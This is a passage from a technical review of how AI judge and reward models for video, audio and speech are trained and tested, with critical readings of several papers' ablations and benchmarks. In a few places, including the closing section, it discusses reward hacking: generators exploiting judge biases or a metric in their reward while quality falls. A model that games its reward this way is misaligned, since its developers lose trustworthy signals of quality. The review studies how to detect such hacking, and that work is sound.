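Selecting pairs where a judge disagrees with the label raises the share of mislabelled pairs. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong at random and the judge picks the better candidate 80% of the time. The judge will disagree with the label on 18% of pairs because the judge is wrong, and on another 8% because the label is wrong. Wrong labels then make up 31% of the selected pairs, about three times their share of the whole set.

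Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, used a similar filter. They had GPT-4o judge 200,000 pairs, up to three times each, and trained with reinforcement learning on the pairs where its first verdict didn't match the label. They say the answers in these pairs differ less. But they ran GPT-4o at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from its output, so a second attempt would usually repeat the first. The selected pairs may therefore be mostly ones where GPT-4o consistently disagrees with the label, and some of those labels will be wrong.

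### Keeping the updates stable

R1-Reward's main contribution is StableReinforce, an algorithm that prevents training from breaking down. It modifies Reinforce++, which is related to GRPO but normalises rewards over a whole batch instead of over the judgments of one pair.

The usual clipping limits how much a token with a positive advantage can gain, but it doesn't limit the loss when a token has a negative advantage and its probability has already risen sharply. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a token with an advantage of −1 goes from a probability of about 0.005% to 90%. The ratio of the new probability to the old is about 20,000, and so is the loss. One such token can outweigh the rest of the batch. StableReinforce caps the ratio at 1,000 before it enters the loss formula.

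A second change in StableReinforce sets any advantage beyond ±3 to zero. If a batch contains 255 correct verdicts and one wrong one, for example, normalisation gives the wrong verdict an advantage of about −16, so the filter removes it. The filter would never act on standard GRPO with eight judgments per pair, where right-or-wrong rewards can't produce an advantage beyond ±2.65, and it starts to matter only with groups of more than ten. The one wrong verdict in a batch may come from a mislabelled pair, but the filter also discards it when it is the only real mistake the judge could learn from.

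The third change concerns judges that argue for one answer and then name the other. A separate model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, checks whether the reasoning and the verdict agree, and the reward becomes

Reward = Result × (1 + 0.5 × Consistency) + 0.5 × Format

where each term is 1 or 0. A correct, consistent and well-formatted judgment earns 2 points, and a correct but inconsistent one earns 1.5. A wrong verdict earns at most 0.5, so the judge can't profit from arguing consistently for the wrong answer.

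Zhang and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. Removing either of the first two lowered accuracy and made training less stable. Removing the consistency check made the judge's output too unreliable to evaluate properly. With plain Reinforce++, training failed completely, and the model produced garbled text of the maximum length. These results show that the fixes made this training run work, but not that reinforcement learning beats other methods.

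The judge trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) already did better than a Bradley–Terry judge trained on the same 200,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the SFT judge receiving both answers together. If they are right, part of R1-Reward's lead over older judges comes from pairwise judging and would remain without reinforcement learning.

The paper also reports that at least one of 15 sampled verdicts was right on nearly every pair, and concludes that the judge has the potential to classify all of them correctly. This is very weak evidence, because there are only two possible verdicts, and flipping a coin 15 times per pair would give at least one right verdict on 99.997% of pairs.

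### Separating the reasoning from the score

Some researchers combine the two methods. In *Think, then Score*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built DeScore, which judges how well a generated video fits its prompt. DeScore first writes an analysis of one video, followed by a special token. A small scoring layer then turns the model's internal state at that token into a score. GRPO trains the analysis, and the Bradley–Terry loss trains the score.

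They give two reasons for this split. When a generative judge writes its score as a token, training treats a 4 and a 1 as equally wrong if the right score is 5, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss trains the model to raise the preferred sample's score and lower the other's. They also argue that GRPO training gets noisier as judgments get longer.

Wang and colleagues derive the second point by arguing that the variance of the GRPO update grows in proportion to the judgment's length. Their derivation leaves out the division by length in their own training loss. With that division included, the variance would shrink as judgments get longer. The useful signal would shrink too, so updates from long judgments could still be noisier relative to that signal, but the derivation doesn't establish this.

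DeScore trained its reward model in two stages on 22,000 pairs labelled by people. In the first stage, the model learned from analyses written in advance, using the Bradley–Terry loss. The researchers hid the analyses at random in some examples. In the second stage, the model wrote its own analyses, eight per video. GRPO rewarded format, length and accurate scores on five aspects, such as subject and camera movement, while the Bradley–Terry loss kept adjusting the overall score.

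The table gives accuracy in per cent with ties left out. The VideoGen-RewardBench column covers fit to the prompt only.

| Training | Own test set | GenAI-Bench | VideoGen-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, no written analysis | 58.8 | 58.5 | 58.9 |
| Bradley–Terry, with analysis | 61.5 | 63.6 | 65.4 |
| Bradley–Terry, analysis sometimes hidden | 65.6 | 68.5 | 67.2 |
| The same, then GRPO alone | 69.1 | 75.4 | 64.8 |
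| The same, then GRPO and Bradley–Terry (DeScore) | 73.4 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO, verdict written as text | 68.3 | 69.7 | 71.2 |

This is better evidence for written reasoning than the UnifiedReward-Think results, because the first two rows differ only in the analysis. The analysis added between 2.7 and 6.5 points before any reinforcement learning, and hiding it at random added more. The researchers had kept only analyses that pointed to the preferred video, so during training a scoring layer could succeed by reading the text and ignoring the clip, even though the text may be wrong at test time.

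In the second stage, GRPO alone improved accuracy on two test sets but lowered it by 2.4 points on VideoGen-RewardBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that the analyses improved but the scoring layer no longer matched them. Adding the Bradley–Terry loss fixed this. But they did not run the second stage with the Bradley–Terry loss alone, so some of DeScore's final gain may come simply from more Bradley–Terry training.

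The generative version in the last row scored lower than DeScore on all three test sets, even though its GRPO stage used additional data. It still scored 9.5 to 12.3 points higher than the purely discriminative version, the opposite of what Wei and colleagues found on VURB. The results may differ because the answers in VURB already contain long chains of reasoning about the video, which a discriminative judge can read, while a generated clip comes with no such text unless the judge writes it. The training sets also differ in size, and the generative version of DeScore learned from analyses by Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the discriminative version did not.

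Scores from different papers are hard to combine. UnifiedReward-Think got 70.9% on GenAI-Bench when Wang and colleagues ran it, but its developers reported 82.3%. A difference that large is a reason to trust only comparisons made within one paper.

### Writing the criteria first

In *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the judge writes a rubric before it receives the video, so it can't choose criteria to suit a particular clip. It bases the rubric on the prompt and the quality to be judged, such as lighting or action, and includes several criteria, a weight for each, and advice on how to apply them. It then scores the video on each criterion, and the weighted sum is the final score.

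RewardVerse also changes how the judge outputs a score. The judge assigns probabilities to the tokens "1" to "5" instead of writing a number, and a program takes the average weighted by those probabilities. This helps separate close pairs. When Tang and colleagues had an untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B write its scores as text, it gave both videos the same score in 182 of 240 pairs. With the probability-weighted score, only one pair tied, and the model ranked 79.5% of the rest correctly. Written scores would get about 60% if ties earned half credit. The improvement of about 19 points required no training, so researchers who change both the output format and the training method can easily credit the wrong one.

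Adding a fixed rubric to the untrained model spread its scores more widely but didn't help it rank pairs. Accuracy was 75.4% with the rubric and 79.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The rubric made direct comparisons of two videos more consistent: swapping their order changed the verdict on 79% of 48 pairs without the rubric and 56% with it. Both rates are worse than the 50% expected from random verdicts, so Tang and colleagues had RewardVerse score each video alone.

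The scorer was trained in two stages on only 480 pairs, 30 for each of 16 aspects of quality. In the first stage, GRPO rewarded it for scoring the preferred video higher by a wider margin, using rubrics prepared in advance. A second loss compared the predicted margin with the margin between human scores. If people rated two clips half a point apart and the judge rated them two points apart, this loss pulled the judge's scores closer together, whereas Bradley–Terry training on a single label would have pushed them further apart.

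In the second stage, GRPO trained the judge to write rubrics that separate the preferred video from the other. The scorer now learned only from the human margins because, as Tang and colleagues point out, it could otherwise increase its reward just by exaggerating the difference between the videos.

They tested the results by correlating the judge's scores with human ratings on EvalVerse, a benchmark for generated video.

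| Version | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Full training | 0.530 |
| Without the second stage | 0.456 |
| Without the first stage | 0.431 |
| Rubrics without advice on applying them | 0.497 |
| No rubric, trained on the same 480 pairs | 0.439 |
| No rubric, no training | 0.361 |

With the same data, the rubric version did clearly better than direct training. But each stage combines GRPO with the loss on human margins, and no version uses the margin loss without GRPO, so the contribution of reinforcement learning is unknown.

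The small training set also limits how far RewardVerse generalises. It scored 62.3% on the prompt-fit part of VideoGen-RewardBench, a quality it hadn't trained on. DeScore, which trained on 22,000 pairs for that quality, scored 76.8%.

### Looking at more frames while reasoning

Better training can't help a judge that never receives the frame that decides the comparison. *VR-Thinker* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets the judge request more frames while it reasons. The judge starts with eight frames from the input. If these don't settle the comparison, it requests others and continues reasoning with them. In the example of the window and the lamp, it could request frames from between the two events.

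Each frame takes about 500 tokens, so the judge keeps requested frames for only a few rounds and writes a short summary of what they showed. With eight starting frames, four more per request and a memory of two rounds, it holds at most 16 frames, or about 8,000 tokens, however many requests it makes. Once a frame is dropped, the judge can recover a detail missing from its summary only by requesting the frame again.

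Like UnifiedReward-Think, the judge first learns to imitate GPT-4o, then is fine-tuned on its own correct judgments, and finally is trained with GRPO. The reward depends on its verdicts on several aspects of quality as well as its overall verdict, and an extra reward encourages it to improve its answer as it gathers frames.

Wang and colleagues argue that scoring several verdicts makes lucky guesses less of a problem. With three possible verdicts on each of three aspects and on the overall result, a guess gets all four right once in 81 tries, instead of once in three for a single verdict. Because guesses rarely earn full marks, GRPO can more easily separate careful judgments from lucky ones. Guessing still earns a third of the accuracy reward on average, since each verdict earns partial credit and is right a third of the time.

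VR-Thinker reached 82.3% on GenAI-Bench and 80.5% on VideoGen-RewardBench. UnifiedReward-Think reported the same figures without frame requests. These scores are for the finished system, so they don't isolate the benefit of requesting more frames. Both benchmarks use clips lasting a few seconds, where eight frames already cover much of what happens, so longer videos would be a better test.

### How much the reinforcement-learning stage added

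The table compares judges immediately before and after reinforcement learning. Each reinforcement learning stage also introduced something else, such as new pairs or a second loss. None of the comparisons includes a judge that continued with the earlier training method on the same new pairs, with a similar amount of computation, which would be needed to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

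None of these papers reports accuracy on close pairs separately. UnifiedReward-Think used GRPO on pairs the model had judged incorrectly, but its tests mix easy and hard pairs, so a gain of three points could come from either kind. Scores are accuracy in per cent, except for RewardVerse, where they are correlations.

| Judge and test | Before | After | Change | Also new in that stage | Close pairs reported separately |
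|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGRM, VURB | 52.4 | 59.3 | +6.9 | All 245,000 training pairs | No |
| Omni-Reward's GRPO judge, seven tasks | 67.4 | 69.7 | +2.3 | All 10,000 training pairs | No |
| UnifiedReward-Think, GenAI-Bench video | 78.9 | 82.3 | +3.4 | Pairs it had got wrong | No |
| UnifiedReward-Think, VideoGen-RewardBench | 79.7 | 80.5 | +0.8 | Pairs it had got wrong | No |
| DeScore with GRPO alone, GenAI-Bench | 68.5 | 75.4 | +6.9 | Target scores for five aspects | No |
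| DeScore with GRPO alone, VideoGen-RewardBench | 67.2 | 64.8 | −2.4 | Target scores for five aspects | No |
| RewardVerse, second stage, EvalVerse | 0.456 | 0.530 | +0.074 | More training on human margins | No |

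## Results when trained judges select answers or train generators

Many benchmark pairs have a clear winner or come from two different models. A judge used to select answers or train a generator usually compares outputs from the same model, which are often close in quality. *VA-Judger* reports that its judge matches human choices on 76% of easy pairs but only 66% of same-generator pairs.

Suppose a generator makes eight clips, and both their quality and the judge's errors follow normal distributions. By a rough calculation, a perfect judge would, on average, pick a clip 1.4 standard deviations better than a random one. A judge that is right on 76% of pairs would gain about 1.0 standard deviations, and one that is right on 66% about 0.7. The 66% judge's own scores would still put its pick 1.4 standard deviations above average, because picking the highest score favours clips that the judge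 overrates.

These errors matter more when the judge trains a generator than when it selects answers. Best-of-N only chooses among outputs the model already produces, whereas training changes the model. If the judge favours loud speech, for example, a speech generator can learn to make clips louder than any in the judge's training data.

### Selecting among several answers

When questions have fixed options, the developer can use a majority vote instead of best-of-N, taking the answer that most of the samples give without running a judge. A judge improves on this vote only when it picks a correct answer that was outvoted, and it does worse when it overrules a correct majority.

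Kong and colleagues tested their judge, Omni-RRM, against this majority vote. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B wrote five answers to each question, and Omni-RRM chose one by comparing them in pairs. Its choices were slightly more accurate than the vote's, by 0.6 points on MMMU (questions about images), 0.9 on Video-MME (video) and 1.7 on AVQA (video with sound).

The next table compares judges by their gain over a single answer, which includes any gain a vote would have achieved. The times are for one comparison on a single RTX 3090 graphics card.

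| Test | Judge | Gain over one answer (points) | Tokens written | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | LLaVA-Critic | 0.3 | 120 | 1.5 |
| MMMU | UnifiedReward-Think | 1.2 | 184 | 2.3 |
| MMMU | Omni-RRM | 1.0 | 265 | 3.6 |
| Video-MME | UnifiedReward-Think | 0.9 | 189 | 3.3 |
| Video-MME | Omni-RRM | 1.3 | 271 | 4.0 |
| AVQA | Omni-RRM | 2.3 | 234 | 3.7 |

On images, UnifiedReward-Think gained slightly more than Omni-RRM in less time, although Kong and colleagues describe Omni-RRM's gains as the largest on every kind of input. Omni-RRM has a clearer advantage on video and can also judge sound, which the other two models can't.

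Written judgments are slow when there are many candidates. Comparing every pair among five answers takes ten comparisons, or about 40 seconds per video question if they run one after another. A knockout tournament needs only four comparisons, or about 16 seconds, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer. Written judgments gain about one point over a vote among the answers, which adds no judging time, so many developers would probably do better to spend that time on a stronger answering model.

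Wei and colleagues report much larger gains on Video-Holmes, a set of questions that require reasoning about videos. Accuracy was 44.7% without selection. When their judges chose among eight candidate answers per question, accuracy rose to 63.5% with the discriminative judge, VideoDRM, and to 54.8% with the generative judge, VideoGRM. Both judges also beat a majority vote.

These figures leave out every question on which all eight candidates were right or all eight were wrong. No judge can change the result on those questions, so leaving them out is reasonable when comparing judges, but it makes the benefit to a user look larger than it is. If 40% of the questions had a mix of right and wrong candidates, VideoDRM's gain of 18.8 points would shrink to 7.5 points over the whole test. Kong and colleagues kept all the questions, so their reported gains already include this reduction.

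The two studies also use different baselines. The gains of 0.6 to 1.7 points are measured against a majority vote, and the 18.8-point gain against no selection. Wei and colleagues also used eight candidates instead of five, and about 4,000 of their judges' training pairs came from the Video-Holmes training set, which has similar questions. The difference in gains therefore doesn't show that VideoDRM is the better judge.

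On VideoMME, the video test that Kong and colleagues also used, Wei and colleagues call their judges' improvement over a majority vote "modest", even though they again left out the questions that selection can't affect. VideoDRM also did slightly worse with six candidates than with four. Extra candidates make it more likely that one is correct, but also that the judge overrates a wrong one.

Every Video-Holmes question in this test has at least one correct candidate answer, so a perfect judge would score 100%. VideoDRM achieved about a third of the possible gain, and VideoGRM achieved less than a fifth. VideoDRM also needs less compute to run, because it scores each answer separately without generating text.

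### Training a generator of video with sound

Majority voting doesn't work for generated clips, because no two are the same, so there is no shared answer to count. *VA-Judger* tests its judge on this harder task by using it as the reward for training LTX-2, a 19-billion-parameter model that generates video and sound together.

For each prompt, LTX-2 made eight clips of about five seconds, and the judge compared all 28 pairs. In each comparison, it scored both clips from 1 to 10 on each of five criteria. The researchers averaged each clip's scores over its seven comparisons, which reduces the random error in single judgments. The audio-quality score then trained the part of LTX-2 that generates sound, and the video-quality score trained the part that generates pictures. The average of the other three scores (fit to the prompt, consistency of sound and picture, and completeness) trained both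 parts.

The run lasted 400 updates and changed only small add-on weights called LoRA adapters. The researchers compared the result with the original LTX-2 and two other trained versions. One was trained the same way, but with rewards from Qwen3-Omni, the model VA-Judger started from, before any training as a judge. The other, OmniNFT, was trained with rewards from separate automatic metrics for picture, sound and synchronisation.

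The table shows some of the results on 200 new prompts. Higher scores are better except for synchronisation error, which a neural network estimates from the clip.

| Measure | LTX-2 | Untuned judge | OmniNFT | VA-Judger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 2.248 | 2.908 | 3.727 | 3.942 |
| Motion quality | 0.697 | 0.635 | 0.947 | 1.183 |
| Audio quality | 4.767 | 4.900 | 5.399 | 5.610 |
| Similarity of sound and picture | 0.091 | 0.142 | 0.154 | 0.265 |
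| Synchronisation error | 0.430 | 0.335 | 0.226 | 0.592 |
| Share of human choices | 10.1% | – | 27.6% | 62.3% |

The version of LTX-2 trained with VA-Judger came first on 17 of the 20 automatic metrics. As a control, training with the untuned judge also improved 16 of the 20 over the original LTX-2, so some of the improvement comes from the training procedure and the base model's existing ability to judge. Training with the untuned judge gave about 40% of VA-Judger's gain in visual quality and about 16% of its gain in audio quality.

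The human comparison is stronger evidence, since the paper's tests show that such metrics predict human choices poorly. Twenty adults each chose the best of three clips for all 200 prompts. They picked the VA-Judger version more than twice as often as OmniNFT's and six times as often as the original. But the researchers left out the version trained with the untuned judge, so the comparison doesn't show how much VA-Judger's own training contributed to people's preference.

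### Why the synchronisation error rose

Training with VA-Judger raised the synchronisation error by 38%, from 0.430 to 0.592. The judge may fail to detect timing errors, or the metric may measure them poorly.

The metric agrees with human choices on 66.25% of easy pairs but only 49.2% of same-generator pairs, which is no better than guessing. However, people were judging the whole clip, so even a perfect measure of timing would score about 50% if they usually chose for other reasons, such as distorted speech or a deformed hand.

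The researchers attribute OmniNFT's low error to its reward, which includes this same metric, and they suggest that OmniNFT exploited it. That may explain why OmniNFT did best, but not why the VA-Judger version did worse than the original LTX-2. In the control, which used the same prompts and settings, training with the untuned judge lowered the error to 0.335. This result is hard to reconcile with the metric being useless, and something about VA-Judger's scores seems to have raised the generator's error.

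The reward did little to encourage the generator to keep sounds in time with the picture. The consistency criterion covers both whether a sound suits the picture and whether it comes at the right moment, and it counts for only a third of the shared reward. A clip with a fitting door slam that comes slightly late could still score well on consistency. It could also score well on the measure of similarity between sound and picture, which nearly tripled.

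Timing probably got worse, though viewers either didn't notice or cared more about the other improvements. To check, researchers could ask people to compare the clips on timing alone. They could also shift a clip's sound by known amounts and measure how large the shift must be before VA-Judger gives the clip a lower score.

### Training a speech model

In *GSRM*, Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026) used a generative judge to train a voice assistant at Meta. The judge takes one recording at a time, writes notes on features such as the pitch, loudness and length of vowels, then rates qualities such as intonation and pacing from 1 to 5.

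For each of 9,200 spoken prompts, the assistant produced four replies, and GRPO reinforced those with the highest average ratings. The reward also included a rating of how simple and conversational the wording was. Training ran for up to 2,000 steps with a KL penalty.

In a test on 50 new prompts, with five raters for each, the trained assistant sounded more natural than the original on 82% of prompts, less natural on 12% and equally natural on 6%. With only 50 prompts, the 95% interval for the win rate is about 69% to 90%, still a clear improvement. The trained assistant also won on tone (74% to 18%), intonation (66% to 16%) and pacing (60% to 10%).

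The human test didn't include a version trained with a different reward, so it can't separate the effect of the judge's quality from the effect of extra training. It also measured how the replies sounded, not whether they remained accurate or useful. An assistant could sound more natural by giving shorter, simpler answers, and this test wouldn't detect the loss of information.

Shen and colleagues reduced noise by running the judge 20 times on each reply and averaging the ratings, although the same passage mentions eight judgments. At 20 runs, the four replies to one prompt require 80 written judgments. In a separate test, averaging more judgments brought the ratings closer to people's ratings, and most of the improvement came from the first four. Averaging can help with close replies, since a single set of whole-number ratings often produces ties. But it removes only random errors, so a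 bias towards cheerful voices, for example, would tend to appear in all 20 judgments and remain in the average.

### Training a video generator for visual quality

To improve visual quality, Tang and colleagues trained the video generator Wan-2.2-A14B with GRPO, using RewardVerse, their judge that writes its own criteria. For comparison, they trained another copy with VideoReward, a discriminative judge.

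| Automatic measure | Before training | Trained with VideoReward | Trained with RewardVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging quality | 0.640 | 0.648 | 0.653 |
| Overall quality | 0.808 | 0.804 | 0.809 |
| Match to the prompt | 0.428 | 0.392 | 0.446 |

Both judges improved imaging quality slightly. They differed mainly in their effect on the match to the prompt, which fell by 8% with VideoReward and rose by 4% with RewardVerse. A developer who tracked only visual quality would have missed the decline. These measures are all automatic, and the differences in quality are small enough that viewers might not notice them.

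When a judge gives similar videos almost identical scores, the generator may learn from random differences between equally good clips, because standard GRPO magnifies small differences in reward. Tang and colleagues argue that many judges score this way and that it leaves reinforcement learning with little to learn from. This is true of exact ties, but when scores are close without being equal, learning from random differences is the greater danger. A wider range of scores helps only if the extra spread reflects real differences in quality.

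### What successful training implies about close pairs

A generator can improve even when each metric in its reward is very poor at judging close pairs, so the improvement doesn't prove that the reward can judge them well. OmniNFT's reward combined five metrics. Each alone matched human choices only 49% to 53% of the time on same-generator pairs in *VA-Judger*'s benchmark, yet people chose OmniNFT's clips almost three times as often as the original LTX-2's. The metrics may work better in combination, or training may have relied on prompts where one clip was much better than the others.

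The same result is encouraging for developers with an imperfect judge. A judge that is right on 66% of close pairs can still be useful for training, because random errors partly cancel over thousands of prompts. Systematic errors don't cancel, and the rise in synchronisation error after only 400 updates may be an example of this.

Testing a judge's accuracy during training would be more informative than testing the finished generator. Researchers could save groups of candidates from the start, middle and end of a run and compare the judge's rankings with people's. Neither *VA-Judger* nor Shen and colleagues reports such a test. Accuracy could easily fall during training, both because the generator moves away from the clips the judge learned from and because its outputs may become more alike. VA-Judger was already slightly less accurate, at 63.4%, on clips from generators absent from its training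 data.

The length of the training run matters too. In the run by Su and colleagues, described at the start, the reward rose for 1,000 steps while motion and image quality fell. The LTX-2 run was less than half as long, so it may have stopped before a similar decline. The voice assistant trained for up to 2,000 steps and still sounded better at the end, which is more reassuring, though quality could have peaked earlier. To detect reward hacking, a developer needs human ratings at several points in the run, including ratings of qualities that the judge doesn't score. If the judge's reward keeps rising after those ratings level off or fall, the developer should stop training or return to an earlier version.
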